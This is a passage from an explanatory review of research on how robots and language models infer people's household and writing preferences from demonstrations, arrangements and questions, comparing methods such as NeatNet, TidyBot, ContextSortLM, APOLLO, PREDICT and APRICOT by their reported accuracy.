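People largely agree on where plates go, so the average position was a slightly better prediction than a personalized one. Fork placement varies from person to person, but a knife on the left of the plate suggests that the fork goes on the right. NeatNet can infer this only because it was trained on how other people lay their tables.

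The eight test users also rated arrangements from 0 to 10, giving NeatNet's reconstructions of their own scenes an average of 8.76 and their original arrangements 8.51. With so few raters, the difference may be due to chance. Kapelyukh and Johns suggest that NeatNet uses other people's habits to correct careless placements. This could also straighten something that a person had deliberately left crooked.

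### Rules from a language model

A language model can replace the data from other people, because it has learned from text which objects are alike and which of their properties people care about. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) gave a robot a few typed examples of where objects go, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The language model summarised these as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes go in the closet, and applied it to new objects.

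In 96 test scenarios, with two examples for each drawer, shelf or other container, the method chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. Without examples, the language model was right 45.6% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for guessing. With the examples but no summary, it was right 78.5% of the time. When a person wrote the summary, the method's accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.5%, so most of its mistakes came from poor summaries.

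However, the researchers made up the preferences themselves and chose examples for every container. Forty survey participants judged whether placements fitted the examples, not whether they would want their own belongings there.

### Arrangements by real people

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, built a harder test, PARSEC, from the choices of 72 online workers. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in the same pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. The programs had to complete one of the six arrangements, and could use the other five or the objects already in place:

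| Program | What it used from this person | Objects placed where the person had put them |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five earlier arrangements and the current one | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions | Five earlier arrangements and the current one | 53% |
| TidyBot | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | The current arrangement | 37% |
| NeatNet | Earlier arrangements | 28% |

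TidyBot's accuracy was less than half of what it had been on the made-up preferences. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that a real person's arrangements of a fridge resembled each other less than arrangements generated from a fixed rule did. TidyBot also had to work from one arrangement picked at random, which may have left some shelves empty. NeatNet could learn from only about four other people per piece of furniture, instead of 67.

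ContextSortLM is a language-model method that records several acceptable places for each kind of object. Ramachandruni and Chernova think ordinary written summaries overgeneralise, which leads the robot to put too many things together.

These scores probably understate how useful the programs would be. Someone who wants all the mugs together may not mind which shelf they are on, but a program gets no credit if it puts them on a different shelf from the one the person chose. The language models in this comparison date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. However, no model can reliably predict a choice that the person makes differently each time.

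The researchers also asked 108 people to judge the predictions. On furniture with several types of surface, 61% said that ContextSortLM's arrangement perfectly matched the person's preferences, and 7% said so of APRICOT's. On plain vertical shelves, APRICOT did slightly better, with 45% to ContextSortLM's 41%. The judges had not made the original arrangements, so their answers reflect how the preferences looked to outsiders.

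Information about other people may matter less once a robot has seen five arrangements. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) trained a small model only on each person's own arrangements, and it also scored 59% on PARSEC. Their full system, APOLLO, which uses a language model when the small model's prediction is uncertain, scored 61%.

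### When the person is unusual

*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes that people organise their homes by four principles: practical use of space, convenience for their habits, keeping related things together, and common sense. A robot using these principles could make a reasonable guess about where to put a new saucepan without any examples. It would do worse with some of the people Collin and Ayub describe, such as someone who keeps things in view because they forget what they can't see.

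A correct prior can still lead to the wrong conclusion about such a person. Suppose that 5% of people always keep their medicine on the worktop as a reminder, and the rest leave it there by accident one day in ten. If a robot sees medicine on the worktop once, the probability that it belongs there is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 34%

so the robot will put it away. This is the right decision for most people whose medicine is on the worktop, but it is wrong for everyone who needs the reminder. If the robot sees the medicine there on a second, independent day, the probability rises to 84%.

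Collin and Ayub tested programs on 30 invented users with unusual but consistent habits. Some kept everything within easy reach, for example, while others refused to put most objects on the furniture at all. The programs could leave an object unplaced if they thought the user would. The table shows how often they were right:

| Program | All objects | Objects the user put somewhere | Objects the user left out |
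|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Small model trained on this user only | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

The language model usually put away objects that the user would have left out, as expected if it treated these users as typical. It was still the best at choosing where to put the objects that the user would have put away. The small model had its biggest lead on users who left out 72% of the objects. It scored 77% on them, but a program that never put anything away would have scored about 72%. Another language model invented all these users, and Collin and Ayub warn against treating the users' habits as validated human preferences.

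Some tests of personalisation cannot detect this error. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) adapts a dataset in which different people marked acceptable places for household objects. It treats the most common answer for each object as the preference of a single "user". If six people in ten keep pans in a top cabinet and four keep them in a drawer, this user keeps them in the cabinet. A program that ignored individual differences and always gave the most common answer would score well.

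### One to three demonstrations

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* represents a goal as a short computer program. It fills in information missing from a demonstration by considering other ways the task could have been done. Given a demonstration, a vision-language model proposes programs that might explain it. For each program, a planner finds efficient ways to carry out the task, including ones the demonstrator did not use. The system then scores the programs and feeds the results back to the vision-language model to get better proposals.

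A proposal scores higher if it makes the demonstration look efficient and rules out much of what the demonstrator could otherwise have done. Suppose someone carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. If only one in twenty efficient ways to move the mug keeps it upright, the demonstration favours "keep it upright" over "put it on the coaster" by 20 to 1. Three independent demonstrations of this kind favour it by 8,000 to 1.

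The researchers tested whether the inferred program would produce the right behaviour in new scenes:

| Test | One demonstration | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sorting tasks | 30% | 59% |
| The same tasks, without the planner's scores | 19% | 22% |
| Four tasks for a real robot arm | 42% | 57% |

Without the planner's scores, two extra demonstrations made little difference. The vision-language model was given more examples, but no scores to show which explanation fitted them best.

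Harder tasks included conditions, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes if there isn't. A single demonstration can show only one of these two cases. With three demonstrations, the method succeeded in 24% of tasks from a set that included conditions and counting.

On the real robot, the system recovered the demonstrator's intention in three of the four tasks, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. The extra demonstrations improved details of the program, such as which objects it applied to. The success rates in the table measure the planned behaviour, which the robot sometimes failed to carry out because it missed or dropped an object.

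### Learning how someone writes

A finished email is also a snapshot, since it usually shows none of the drafts that came before it. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, had a language model infer a user's preferences by attempting the same writing task:

1. The model writes its own version, using any preferences it has already inferred.
2. It compares this version with the user's and revises the list of preferences to explain the differences. It then writes another version, and repeats the process up to three times.
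3. It splits the preferences into parts, so that "use short sentences and emojis" becomes two separate preferences.
4. It checks each part against the user's other writing, on a scale from −2 for a strong contradiction to 2 for strong confirmation, and drops any part that averages less than 0.25.

The model's own version approximates what the user might have written without the preferences still missing from the list. The final check removes accidents, but it can also remove real preferences that apply only sometimes. If someone uses emojis in two emails to friends and none in three to colleagues, the scores might be 2, 2, −1, −1 and −1. They average 0.2, so the model would drop the preference.

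The researchers tested the method on summaries and emails by simulated users, each of whom supplied five examples. They scored how well the model's writing showed the user's true preferences, again from −2 to 2:

| What the model had | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| Preferences inferred by CIPHER, an earlier method | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| Preferences inferred by PREDICT | 0.78 | 1.10 |
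| The user's earlier writing | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| PREDICT's preferences and the earlier writing | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| The user's true preferences | 1.68 | 1.84 |

Giving the model the earlier writing worked at least as well as giving it PREDICT's list. The earlier writing was especially effective for formats such as screenplays, which are easier to copy than to describe. PREDICT was better at capturing tone, such as a sharply critical style. More examples improved performance, but the first one helped most.

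Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose preferences that differed from the way language models normally write, so that a model could not do well by treating everyone as typical. But GPT-4o both played the users and inferred their preferences, and it may be better at recognising habits in its own writing than in a real person's. The researchers say that a full trial with people is still needed.

In a second test, simulated users walked around a grid collecting objects with colours and shapes they liked. They also picked up objects they didn't care about if these were on the way. The language model received a text description that did not reveal whether an object had been on the shortest path, so it could not tell whether a user wanted the object or picked it up because it was convenient. A video of the route could have resolved some of these cases. On average, the overlap between PREDICT's list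 and the true preferences was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Asking instead of watching

In *APRICOT*, Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much a robot gains from asking questions. Their robot puts groceries in a fridge after two demonstrations. It reduces each demonstration to the state of the fridge before and after. If the apples and carrots end up on the top shelf both times, the owner may want all fresh produce there, or may want only the fruit there and put the carrots wherever there is room.

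APRICOT prompts a language model for five preferences that fit both demonstrations and treats them as equally likely. The language model then writes yes-or-no questions about how these preferences differ. APRICOT asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, updates the probabilities and repeats the process. It stops once it has a plan that would work well enough under the preferences that remain plausible.

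The researchers compared four methods on 100 test cases:

| Method | Average number of questions | Correct preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations only | 0 | 35% |
| A language model decides what to ask and when to stop | About 8 | 39% |
| The same, but with a list of candidate preferences | About 4 | 43% |
| APRICOT | 2.15 | 58% |

Which questions a method asked mattered more than how many. The method that asked roughly eight questions often asked about every possible place for one type of food. Even with perfect answers and the best possible questions, identifying one of five equally likely preferences takes 2.4 yes-or-no questions on average. APRICOT can ask fewer because it doesn't need to distinguish between preferences that lead to the same plan.

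Wang and colleagues did not test a third demonstration, so it is unclear whether one would have taught the robot as much as APRICOT's questions did. In the simulated sorting tasks of *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, two extra demonstrations raised the success rate by 28 percentage points. APRICOT's two or so questions raised accuracy by 23 points, but the tasks and measures were too different for a fair comparison. APRICOT also differs from the method without questions in how it generates possible preferences, so the questions may not account for the whole 23-point gain.

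Either a question or an observation can be more informative. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, while seeing which of four equally likely shelves the owner chooses for a new object provides two. But if the owner puts the apples and carrots on the top shelf again, the robot learns almost nothing about which explanation is right. It would learn more by choosing a question whose answer would distinguish the explanations, such as whether the carrots could go on the bottom shelf.

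Asking questions may not help an owner whose preferences are unusual. APRICOT assumes that one of its five candidate preferences is correct or leads to an equally good plan, and a language model is probably most likely to leave out an unusual one. If the owner keeps the carrots on top because a child can reach the bottom shelf and feeds them to the dog, the robot may never ask the relevant question. The tests also replaced the owner with a language model that was given the true preference and could answer at once, whereas a real owner might never have thought about it.

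Some facts are hard to learn without asking or being told. According to *EgoAsk* (2026), a household robot needs to know, among other things, the emotional value of people's belongings and the special uses people give them. For example, a photograph of a chipped mug at the back of a cupboard does not show whether the mug is rubbish or a present from the owner's grandmother.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

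A teacher's choice of examples is itself evidence about the rule being taught. Suppose someone puts three white socks in a drawer, and a robot has to infer whether the drawer is for all socks or only white ones. If the person is just unpacking a wash that contains only white socks, the evidence favours neither rule. But a teacher could have fetched a black sock. If half the socks in the house are black and a teacher with the "all socks" rule picks examples at random, all three will be white only one time in eight, so the three socks favour the "white socks" rule by about 8 to 1. The evidence is even stronger if the teacher is good, because a good teacher would make sure to include a black sock if the rule covered it.

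Teachers may also exaggerate, like the baby on the grid that goes west to make it obvious that it wants the cupcake. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* does not allow for this, because it assumes only that demonstrators act fairly efficiently, even though they are deliberately showing the robot a task. If a demonstrator carries a mug unusually slowly to emphasise that it must stay upright, the method may treat the extra effort as a mistake.

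A robot that learns by watching people do everyday tasks can make the opposite error. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a robot that learned a person's preferences, including the order in which they liked to do things, by watching them do their share of a joint task such as making pizza. Someone who adds the cheese before the tomato may prefer that order, or may have been waiting for the robot to pass the tomato.
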